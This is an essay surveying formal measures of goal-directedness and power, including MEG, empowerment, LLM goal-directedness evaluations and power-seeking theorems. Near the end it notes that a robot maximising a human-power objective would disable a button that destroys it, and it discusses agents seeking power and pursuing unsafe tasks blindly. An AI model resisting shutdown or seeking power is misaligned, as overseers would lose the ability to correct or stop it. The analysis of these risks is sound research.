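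This handles ordinary mistakes. A mediocre chess player still wins far more often than most random programs would, so we can infer that she wants to win. The method fails when mistakes consistently serve some other simple goal. If a gambler wants to get rich but loses money more reliably than almost any random program would, we may infer that he wants to be poor. Kosoy's reply therefore avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion by assuming that people pursue their goals with some success. Without an assumption of this kind, we can't tell from the gambler's behavior whether he wants to lose money.

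Someone else objected that two different utility functions can have the same best policy, so behavior can't reveal which one is right. This is a familiar result in economics and decision theory. Kosoy answered that we may not need to recover the utility function, because the aim might be to observe someone with limited computing power and produce behavior that serves the same goal better.

For that purpose, we need to know what the person values in situations that her own behavior doesn't reach. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions with the same ideal agent as their best policy must agree in a certain local sense, up to a shift and a change of scale. Frank_R, in *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, asked whether we could apply any increasing function to the utilities, such as squaring numbers between 0 and 1. Kosoy said no, because that changes their expected values. Choices between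 gambles reveal more than a ranking of outcomes, as with the holiday lotteries.

The other question was whether we could change the utility function far from what the best policy does. If the ideal agent never performs some action, we can set the utility of everything that follows that action to zero without changing the agent's behavior, because it will still avoid the action. Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture as stated, but thinks other versions may be true.

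The counterexample matters for anyone who wants to help. Suppose a driver never takes the ferry because the crossing is too slow. Her trips are the same whether she likes some places on the other side very much or cares about none of them. If someone builds a bridge, we can't infer from her old trips where she would want to go.

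## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

We can't learn everything a driver wants from her trips, but we can measure how much one particular goal helps us predict them. MacDermott and colleagues define *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, as how much better we predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues the goal than by guessing at random. Like the earlier comparison of agents with devices, MEG puts Dennett's intentional stance into practice, but its baseline is random guessing instead of a mechanism.

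### From a causal model to a score

A mouse is in the middle of a grid, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't.

We start by drawing a causal model, with arrows from causes to effects. The cheese's position affects the mouse's move, and the position and the move determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. We then mark the move as a decision and the cheese as the target of a possible goal, and add a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

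Next we need to know how a system with this goal would behave. We can't assume that it always succeeds, because real agents make mistakes. MEG therefore considers every level of expected utility that the system could attain, and for each level it uses the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random policy that reaches that level. A less random policy would include habits that the goal doesn't explain. For the mouse, these policies form a family with one adjustable number β, called the rationality parameter:

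$$\pi_\beta(\text{toward the cheese})=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}.$$

At β = 0, the mouse is equally likely to go toward the cheese or away from it. It goes toward the cheese almost every time when β is large and positive, and away from it when β is large and negative.

Finally, we choose the policy in the family that best predicts the real moves, and subtract the score of random guessing. A prediction's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that actually occurred. In general,

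$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}E_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

Here π is the real policy, Π<sub>*U*</sub> is the set of maximum entropy policies for the utility function *U*, and the sum runs over all decisions *D*. Each decision has |*D*| options and depends on the variables pa<sub>*D*</sub>. The logarithms are natural, so the score is in nats.

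Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction uses β = ln 2, which also gives the mouse an 80% chance of going to the cheese, and its average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing scores ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats (0.28 bits). We can predict a mouse that always gets the cheese with certainty, so its MEG is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit.

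MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Each trial with the 80% mouse typically multiplies the likelihood ratio by *e*<sup>0.19</sup>, so 24 trials favor the goal-directed policy by about a hundred to one. With the perfect mouse, seven trials are enough to reach that ratio.

### What does and doesn't change the score

Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't affect MEG. Doubling them, for example, just halves the best β. If β were instead fixed at 1, the model would predict that the mouse approaches the cheese 88% of the time, and doubling the utilities would raise this to 98%. The perfect mouse would then look more goal-directed, with a prediction score of −0.02 instead of −0.13, although its preferences are the same. For the 80% mouse, doubling would make the predictions worse than random guessing.

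MEG also stays the same if the utilities change sign. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time still scores 0.19 nats, because the family includes negative values of β. MacDermott and colleagues want to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and consistently avoiding the cheese is as unlikely as consistently finding it. As a result, MEG can't be used to tell whether someone who loses every game of chess wants to win or to lose. They suggest that anyone who dislikes this could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random.

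MEG ranges from zero, which a random policy scores, to the sum of log |*D*| over all decisions, which a policy scores if it is the only optimal policy. The maximum grows with the number of decisions because a longer task offers more chances to see evidence of a goal.

A predictable system can also score zero. If the mouse always goes left, it gets the cheese half the time, so the goal of getting cheese doesn't help us predict its moves. Any system scores zero for a goal it can't affect, because all its policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is random guessing.

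The score also doesn't depend on how a system achieves its expected utility. The log probability of an action under the model is β times its expected utility, minus a term that depends only on the situation, so when we average over the real policy's actions, the policy affects the result only through its expected utility. For example, suppose a mouse always finds the cheese when it is on the right, but only 60% of the time when it is on the left. The mouse succeeds 80% of the time overall, so it scores 0.19 nats, the same as the first mouse, even though its moves are easier to predict for someone who knows its habits.

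### Intermediate goals

If we don't know the utility function, we can choose the variables the goal might concern and take the highest MEG over all utility functions of those variables. For the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions: the mouse likes it, dislikes it or is indifferent.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about goals that lead to other goals. For example, if the mouse's move is connected to tomorrow's hunger only through whether the mouse gets the cheese today, then the mouse's MEG toward the cheese is at least as high as its MEG toward hunger.

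The proof gives each intermediate outcome the average utility of what follows it. If the mouse will be full tomorrow with probability 0.9 after eating the cheese and 0.1 otherwise, and being full has utility 1, then getting the cheese has utility 0.9 and missing it has utility 0.1. Every policy has the same expected utility under both utility functions, so the most random policy with a given expected utility is also the same. We can therefore make any prediction from the earlier goal that we can make from the later one. An agent with a goal for next week also appears to pursue the outcomes tomorrow that lead to it, so we don't have to look far into the future for evidence of a goal.

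The intermediate variable must account for the whole connection between the decision and the goal. The mouse's final position doesn't meet this condition, because being on the left is useful only if the cheese is there. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69 nats toward the cheese but zero toward its own position, since it ends up on each side half the time.

### Computing the score

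MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for *Markov decision processes*, which are multi-step problems in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. If we know the utility function, the algorithm starts with a guess at β and works backward from the last step to find the most random policy for that β. It then raises β if the real policy has higher expected utility than this one, and lowers β if it has less. Prediction quality has a single peak as β varies, so the algorithm can't settle on a β that is only locally best. For a perfect policy, β grows without limit, but the score still approaches a finite value.

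If we don't know the utility function, we can represent it with a neural network, which the algorithm adjusts along with β. This search can stop short of the maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

Both algorithms need to run policies in the environment. We don't need to know the system's real policy if we have records of what it did, because we can average over the recorded actions. This estimate is unbiased only for a model policy chosen in advance, although MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased. If we watch a random mouse once, some value of β fits its move perfectly, and we estimate 0.69 nats instead of zero. The average error shrinks to about 0.005 nats after 100 trials.

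### CliffWorld

The algorithms were tested in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the goal in the top right corner, and a cliff runs along the top row between the two. At each step, there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the agent up an extra square. The reward is +10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy but moved at random with probability ε. When the goal was unknown, the algorithm searched over utility functions of the agent's location.

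| Chance of a random move (ε) | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Noisier policies score lower, as expected. The known-goal score is already very low at ε = 0.1, compared with 37.8 without noise, because mistakes near a cliff lose a lot of utility. This score depends only on expected utility, so a far more random policy must be able to achieve the same expected utility as the ε = 0.1 policy. The unknown-goal score drops less, perhaps because the network can learn a utility function that penalizes falls less.

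In the other experiment, the agent always followed a best policy, but the goal covered between one and four squares.

| Goal squares | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-goal score generally falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying, but it rises slightly from three goal squares to four. The unknown-goal score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares describes its behavior better than its real utility function does. With a single goal square, the unknown-goal score is lower than the known-goal score, which suggests that the search missed the best utility function.

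### Actions and results

Optimization power measures how rare a result is under a baseline, while MEG measures how well a goal predicts actions. The table compares the two in bits for the mouse, using a randomly moving mouse as the baseline for optimization power.

| Chance of getting the cheese | Average optimization power | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
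| 80% | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Optimization power counts lucky outcomes, so a mouse that acts at random scores half a bit on average. The same mouse scores zero on maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), but a mouse that never gets the cheese receives the maximum score.

Optimization power and MEG agree for a perfect agent with an all-or-nothing goal, if its actions alone determine the result. Suppose a driver turns left or right at each of ten junctions, and 4 of the 1,024 possible routes end at the airport. A driver who turns at random arrives on 1 in 256 trips on average, so arriving represents 8 bits of optimization power. The most random policy that always arrives chooses among the four routes with equal probability. It gives the route taken by a driver who always arrives a probability of 1/4, compared with 1/1,024 under random turning, so that driver's MEG is also 8 bits.

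For imperfect agents that do better than random, MEG matches Garrabrant's measure when the baseline is the second argument of the divergence. Both equal the smallest divergence from random action that gives the same expected utility as the agent. The 80% mouse, for example, raises its chance of success from 1/2 to 4/5, a divergence of 0.28 bits.

The measures differ most when an action has large consequences. In the earlier example of two buttons, pressing the better one can score 100 bits of optimization power, but its MEG can't exceed 1 bit.

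### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that MEG gives strange answers in some simple cases. For example, if the grid contains no cheese, every strategy is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

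The zero-influence result implies the opposite, since the mouse scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all behaviors are still equally goal-directed. That is true, but it isn't a problem if MEG measures evidence. A mouse's behavior in a grid without cheese can't provide evidence that it wants cheese if we judge its actions by whether they get it cheese.

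The case does reveal a gap, though. A mouse that searches every corner because it wrongly believes there is cheese seems to be pursuing a goal, but its MEG is zero because the causal model describes the actual grid, not the one the mouse believes in. We could put cheese in the grid on some trials and see how the mouse behaves, but this would be a different experiment.

In another case, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. The stone has only one possible action, so its behavior is the same as random behavior and it scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the zero-influence result may already cover this case.

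They are less sure about replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse's move affects its path, so whether it "affects" the utility may depend on how we draw the model. But the score is zero either way, because the proof requires only that every policy have the same expected utility, which is true even if we draw an arrow from the move to the utility. The score can be positive only if the goal concerns something else, such as which side the mouse falls in from.

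### Two mice

In Rajcic and Søgaard's last case, two mice look for the same cheese and choose at the same time, each seeing the other's choice. The causal model contains a loop, which MEG doesn't allow. Dividing time into short steps can remove the loop, because each mouse then responds to the other's previous move. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that the second mouse still has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first mouse thinks the second will do. Methods that model this reasoning quickly become infeasible to compute.

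MEG doesn't have to model the reasoning, however. We can treat the first mouse and its habits as part of the second mouse's environment, but the score then depends on those habits. Suppose the second mouse can't smell anything and copies the first, and there is enough cheese for both. If the first mouse finds the cheese 90% of the time, copying is the best possible policy and scores 0.69 nats. If the first mouse moves at random, copying scores zero.

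MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one different action at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. MEG is therefore still defined for the two mice, but the example shows that a score from one setting may not carry over to another.

Rajcic and Søgaard use these cases to argue against any objective measure of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues already concede part of this argument when they say that MEG depends heavily on the chosen variables. But two observers who use the same variables, environment and class of goals will calculate the same MEG.

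### Skills that language models leave unused

MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very informative, because a rich enough class of goals fits any fixed way of writing. MEG also doesn't separate willingness from ability. A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time may be doing its best with a poor sense of smell, or it may have a perfect sense of smell and not care much. Both cases score 0.19 nats if the causal model includes only the cheese and the move.

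Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a system's performance with what its abilities would allow:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{E[R]-E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{full}}]-E[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

*R* is the system's actual reward, *R*<sub>random</sub> is the reward for random actions, and *R*<sub>full</sub> is what the system would earn if it used its abilities fully. If the first mouse's nose is right 80% of the time, its score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. The mouse with the perfect nose scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The formula gives 0/0 for both the stone and the black hole, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach could deal with them.

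The tests use a simulated table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. To estimate the model's ability, Everitt and colleagues ask it separately to find the height of a single block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes the same errors and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

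A second task gives the model the heights and asks for two towers as close in height as possible. A third also requires the model to build them, while one action in five goes wrong at random and Wikipedia excerpts sometimes interrupt. The fourth combines the other three. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks.

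Most models fell short of what their skills allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring heights was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower anyway.

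Models ranked roughly the same in goal-directedness across all four tasks, and this ranking differed from their ranking by performance. GPT-4o, for instance, was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measured skills allowed.

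Another possible explanation is that models do worse in longer conversations. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes models use their full ability on the subtasks. Everitt and colleagues use the number of measurements in the single-block task as a separate sign of goal-directedness, which implies that effort varies there too. If a model puts too little effort into both the subtasks and the full task, the method underestimates its ability and overestimates its goal-directedness.

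### Newer models

The eight models are now outdated, and the study left out models that reason at length before acting because those models often invented the environment's replies. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for fifteen newer models, though they don't call it goal-directedness. They predicted how well each model would carry out simulated banking tasks from its scores on seven kinds of benchmark, fitting the prediction only on models from other families.

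| Model | Actual score | Predicted score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.7 | 62.7 | +8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.8 | 66.5 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.1 | 68.3 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8 | 68.5 | −13.7 |

The ranking of these gaps was stable when Guo and colleagues split the tasks into separate groups. But the predictions were off by 4.5 points on average, compared with 5.9 for guessing the average of the other models, so only the largest gaps are informative. The predictions are also based on other companies' models rather than on what the same model can do, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have not used skills it had, or may have lacked some skill that the benchmarks don't test.

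In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through grids toward a goal square. It made more mistakes in larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time.

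When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward it. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A measure based only on the stated goal would count these moves as errors, even though they follow a pattern.

The term *goal-directed* can also be a criticism. *Just Do It!?* (2025) uses "blind goal-directedness" to mean pursuing a task regardless of whether it is feasible or safe, and reports that agents that operate computers did this in 80.8% of cases on average.

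### Looking for goals inside a model

MacDermott and colleagues thought that examining a system's internals might eventually reveal its goals more reliably than observing its behavior. Xu and Rivera (2024) made an early attempt in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They asked how much more likely a policy is to arise from pursuing a randomly chosen reward than from random selection. If a classifier gives a probability *p* that the policy came from pursuing a reward, and both origins were equally likely beforehand, this ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*). Like MEG, the measure compares goals with chance, but it doesn't specify a particular goal.

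In small decision problems with ten states, reward-seeking policies stayed in the same state less often than other policies, and this was the most useful clue for identifying them. Xu and Rivera then trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring some on every word fragment and others on just one. They treated training with a single scored fragment as similar to pursuing a rare, distant reward. A classifier could tell the two kinds of models apart from their activations, the numbers they compute internally, even on a different set of problems. This shows that the kind of training affects the activations, but it is far from showing that the difference represents a goal.

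Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such traces exist in general. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to predict a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that "goals are not directly encoded" because different networks can reach the same goal in different ways. The experiment only weakly supports such a broad claim, because it used raw weights instead of activations and compared separate networks instead of looking for a goal within one.

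In later work, Arghal and colleagues trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. It identified up to 76% of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. This might help with the mouse that searches for cheese that isn't there, because we could judge a system's actions by its beliefs about the world. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58% on average were right in the reconstructed one. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

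However, a wrong move can fit a distorted map by luck, especially in open grids, where two of the four directions are often equally good. The share of wrong moves that fit the reconstructed grid was 88% in grids with few walls but 37% in mazes. Overall, 87% of the model's moves fit the real grid, while 82.5% fit the reconstructed one. By Dennett's standard, attributing the reconstructed beliefs to the model therefore made its behavior slightly harder to predict.

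*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because the researchers changed the internal signal and observed the effect. They gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a list of small tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that gather information from earlier text, whose output indicated which task the model would do next. A description of the task decoded from these heads was right at least 90% of the time three word fragments before the model began to write the code for it. When the researchers copied the heads' output into the model's processing of a program in another language, the model carried out the same task there in 96% of cases, using different code.

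So a language model can represent what it is about to do in a form that we can read and transfer, contrary to the broad version of Rajcic and Søgaard's claim. But disabling the 122 heads did little harm, and performance fell sharply only when Sen Sharma and colleagues disabled 250, so the signal isn't confined to one small set of heads. The tasks also came from the prompt, and the researchers propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions and comparing them with what it has written, rather than carrying a goal forward as it writes. When they changed what the heads read from the instructions partway through a task, the model switched to a different task.

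## Empowerment, a measure of control that needs no goal

To measure a mouse's goal-directedness, we have to choose a goal to test. *Empowerment* needs no goal, because it measures how much a system's actions could affect what the system later senses. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) because researchers who use utility functions have to design and adjust a new one for every problem.

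They treat the world as a communication channel. A system puts in a sequence of *n* actions *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A<sub>n</sub>*, and its sensors give a reading *S<sub>n</sub>* after the last one. Empowerment is the *capacity* of this channel, which is the largest mutual information between actions and reading that any way of choosing the actions can produce:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)}I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n).$$

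The formula maximizes over the probabilities *p* because mutual information depends on how often the system tries each sequence. If the system always tried the same one, the mutual information would be zero. The best *p* is used only to measure what the system can reach, and the system doesn't have to choose sequences with those probabilities.

Empowerment measures both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in their survey of the early work. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* gives an example from a model magnet, in which each site can flip its direction but senses only how well it agrees with its neighbors. Flipping normally reverses the reading, so the site has 1 bit of empowerment. If its neighbors are evenly split, the reading is zero in either direction, so the site has no empowerment.

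### Counting reachable cells

Suppose a robot on a grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and senses its own position. From a given start, each sequence of moves always leads to the same cell, so the mutual information is the entropy of the final position. This entropy is highest when all reachable cells are equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable cells.

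| Starting position | Cells within one step | Empowerment in bits | Cells within two steps | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |

If the robot chooses each move with equal probability, the mutual information is 3.54 bits. Of the 25 two-step sequences, five end where the robot started, while only one leads to each of the four farthest cells. Making the sequences that lead to those four cells more probable raises the mutual information to 3.70 bits.

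### Noise and computation

Randomness that the system can't control adds nothing to its empowerment. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, mutual information is the entropy of the result minus the entropy that remains once we know the action. Suppose a television shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns of static, whatever button we press. Both entropies are 10 bits, so the mutual information is zero.

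With partial control, we have to find the best action probabilities. Suppose one button always leaves a lamp off, and another lights it half the time. If we press them equally often, the mutual information is 0.311 bits. The *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm* improves on this by first computing how far each button's results diverge from the overall results. The divergence is 0.415 bits for the first button and 0.208 for the second. The algorithm then multiplies each button's probability by 2 raised to the power of its divergence, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This lowers the second button's probability from 0.5 to 0.464. Further rounds bring it to 0.4, where both divergences equal 0.322 bits, which is the capacity.

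The algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum, because the problem is concave. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that the algorithm also handles each state without needing results from neighboring states. The difficulty is the number of action sequences. With five possible moves at each step, there are nearly ten million sequences of ten steps.

### Mazes and poles

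Early simulations tested whether empowerment picks out useful positions. In mazes, it was high in cells within a few steps of many others and low in dead ends. A simulated controller that always moved toward higher empowerment swung a pole upright and kept it balanced, without any reward for doing so. Empowerment is higher when the pole is upright because the controller can hold it there or let it fall to either side, while a weak motor can't do much with a hanging pole.

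Salge and colleagues suggest an evolutionary reason for seeking such positions. Being prepared may be a good sign of fitness, and an organism can judge how prepared it is without trying out every possible future. But the pole is a favorable case, because its most empowered position is also the one engineers want. In a maze with food at the end of a blind alley, a robot that sought only empowerment would stay away from the food.

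### How many targets and how good a hit

Empowerment measures how many outcomes a system could bring about, while optimization power measures how good the actual outcome is. A prisoner locked in the best of a thousand rooms has no empowerment, but her location scores about 10 bits of optimization power if all the rooms are equally likely under the baseline. Someone who can walk into any of the rooms has about 10 bits of empowerment, but her optimization power is zero if she chooses the worst one.

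We can still connect the two numbers if the preference ordering is random. The papers on empowerment don't include this connection, but it follows from the earlier formula for picking the best of many random candidates. Suppose a very large outcome space has a uniform baseline, a system can reach *m* of the outcomes, and someone ranks all the outcomes at random. The tail probabilities of the reachable outcomes are then practically *m* independent draws between 0 and 1. If the system takes the best one, its average score is

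$$E[\mathrm{OP}]=\frac{H_m}{\ln2},\qquad 0.83<\frac{H_m}{\ln 2}-\log_2m\le1.44,$$

where *H<sub>m</sub>* is the harmonic number from that formula. The best attainable score is therefore between 0.83 and 1.44 bits above the system's empowerment, log<sub>2</sub>*m*. With two steps on a very large grid, the robot can average 4.59 bits from the open and 3.53 from a corner.

Real preferences are rarely random in this way. If the robot wants to reach the far side of the grid, all 13 cells within two steps rank about the same, so choosing among them is worth much less than the formula implies.

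*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures empowerment per joule of energy, much as Yudkowsky divides optimization power by the resources used.

### Power averaged over goals

Another approach keeps goals but averages over many of them. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alex Turner and colleagues, 2021) defines the power of a state as essentially the best reward a system can get from there, averaged over randomly drawn reward functions. The paper proves that in problems with certain symmetries, the best policies for most reward functions tend to keep more options open.

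If a system can reach *m* outcomes, and the reward for each is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the best reward averages *m*/(*m* + 1). That is 0.93 for the 13 cells in the open and 0.86 for the six in a corner. This kind of power levels off as *m* grows, while empowerment increases by one bit each time *m* doubles.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much we can predict about an agent if we know nothing about its goals. He represents a situation by the set of lotteries over final outcomes that an agent can bring about from there. He imagines an agent that maximizes expected utility, with a utility function drawn from an unknown random process. He assumes that this process doesn't favor any particular outcome, rule out any utility function, or produce agents that are indifferent between all outcomes.

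If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, this agent is more likely to choose the situation with more lotteries. It is practically certain to choose that situation if the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction. Tarsney also compares situations after relabeling the outcomes, since power shouldn't depend on which outcomes an agent controls. An agent is then never less likely to choose the larger set, but is sometimes only equally likely to.

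Many pairs of situations can't be ranked in any of these ways, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could always predict the more likely choice. In the four-outcome version of his counterexample, the first situation lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets the agent raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

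| Measure | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility if one outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Expected utility if one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average over independent utilities between 0 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Empowerment in bits | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The first two rows are Tarsney's, and the others follow from the definitions. Empowerment is twice as high in the first situation, yet an agent that is hard to please would choose the second. Such an agent needs help getting its one good outcome, whereas an agent that is easy to please needs protection from its one bad outcome. The average over goals is a tie only because of how we drew the utilities.

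Tarsney thinks this matters less for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to want such power. He also notes that one agent's power, in his sense, need not reduce anyone else's. If several friends order a pizza together and all of them would accept any suggestion, each one has absolute power over the toppings.

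### Axioms for a person's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want a measure of human power that an AI system could try to increase. They start with a person's capability *C<sub>g</sub>* for each possible goal *g*, which is the probability that she would attain the goal if she pursued it, reduced for delay. They then require, among other things, that

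- it doesn't matter which goals she can attain, only how well she can attain them,
- adding an unattainable goal changes nothing,
- reliable control over a few goals counts for more than unreliable control over many, and
- power adds up over independent situations.

Together with their other axioms and a choice of bits as the unit, this gives

$$I=\log_2\sum_gC_g^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1.$$

With the suggested value ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Suppose instead that she can press one of two buttons, each of which leads to one of two equally likely outcomes, and that all four outcomes are different. She can attain each outcome with a probability of only 1/2, so she has log<sub>2</sub>(4 × ¼) = 0 bits of power. Her empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome always reveals which option she chose.

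The formula also accounts for people's mistakes. Suppose a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. A robot that increased her power by this measure would offer her about 19 options, because with more she would pick the wrong one too often, whereas a robot that maximized her empowerment would offer as many as possible. A drawback of Heitzig and Potham's robot is that, although it would usually let people pause it, it would usually disable a button that destroys it, because the person would lose its help for good.

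*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a robot could serve someone badly by maximizing her empowerment. In the paper's example, a person has four possible goals and three time steps. The robot can either let her move toward her goals, or block her from reaching them and give her a board of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about.

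With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8<sup>3</sup> = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. With access to her goals, she can reach one of the four at any of the three steps or reach none, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. So the robot would give her the useless board. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, but the board also scores higher under the 2005 definition, which counts only final states, by 6 bits to 2.32.

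Empowerment also doesn't measure whether controls do what a person expects. Suppose someone else swaps the functions of two buttons, and the person keeps pressing the one that used to give her what she wants. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, such a swap reduces her success rate from 90% to zero. Her empowerment doesn't change, and an observer can still learn 0.9 bits about her goal from what happens.

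These examples are deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random 50-state environments in which every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped any controls. Even in these environments, the state with the highest empowerment was also the state where outcomes revealed most about the person's goal only 57.8% of the time.

### Control that nobody exercises

The main objection to empowerment is that it measures the capacity for control rather than the control actually exercised. Someone who sits in front of 1,024 working buttons and never presses one has 10 bits of empowerment. Philippe Capdepuy, who extended the measure in 2011 to systems that react to what they sense along the way, acknowledged that it is a potential quantity and that "the actual controller of the agent is not considered".

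The usual reply is that empowerment measures the options a situation gives an agent, not what the agent does with them, and that these options are worth measuring even if the agent never uses them. I think this is a good defense of empowerment as a measure of opportunity, but it means that high empowerment is no evidence that a system is optimizing anything. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) notes that controllers that seek empowerment normally make the same division, using one distribution of actions to score a state and another to decide what to do, and proposes a way to combine them.

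Another reply is to measure what a system actually does. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes *potential* empowerment, the most that a system could achieve in a state, from *effective* empowerment, the influence that its actual policy has. But effective empowerment can be zero even when a system always reaches its goal. If a driver at a junction always wants to go to the airport and always turns toward it, her turn never varies, so the mutual information between her turn and where she ends up is zero. If she wanted to go to each of four places equally often and always got there, the mutual information would be 2 bits. Effective empowerment therefore depends on how varied her goals are as well as on how well she pursues them. Measuring her success on a single trip requires a goal and a baseline, both of which optimization power uses.

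### Measuring language-model agents

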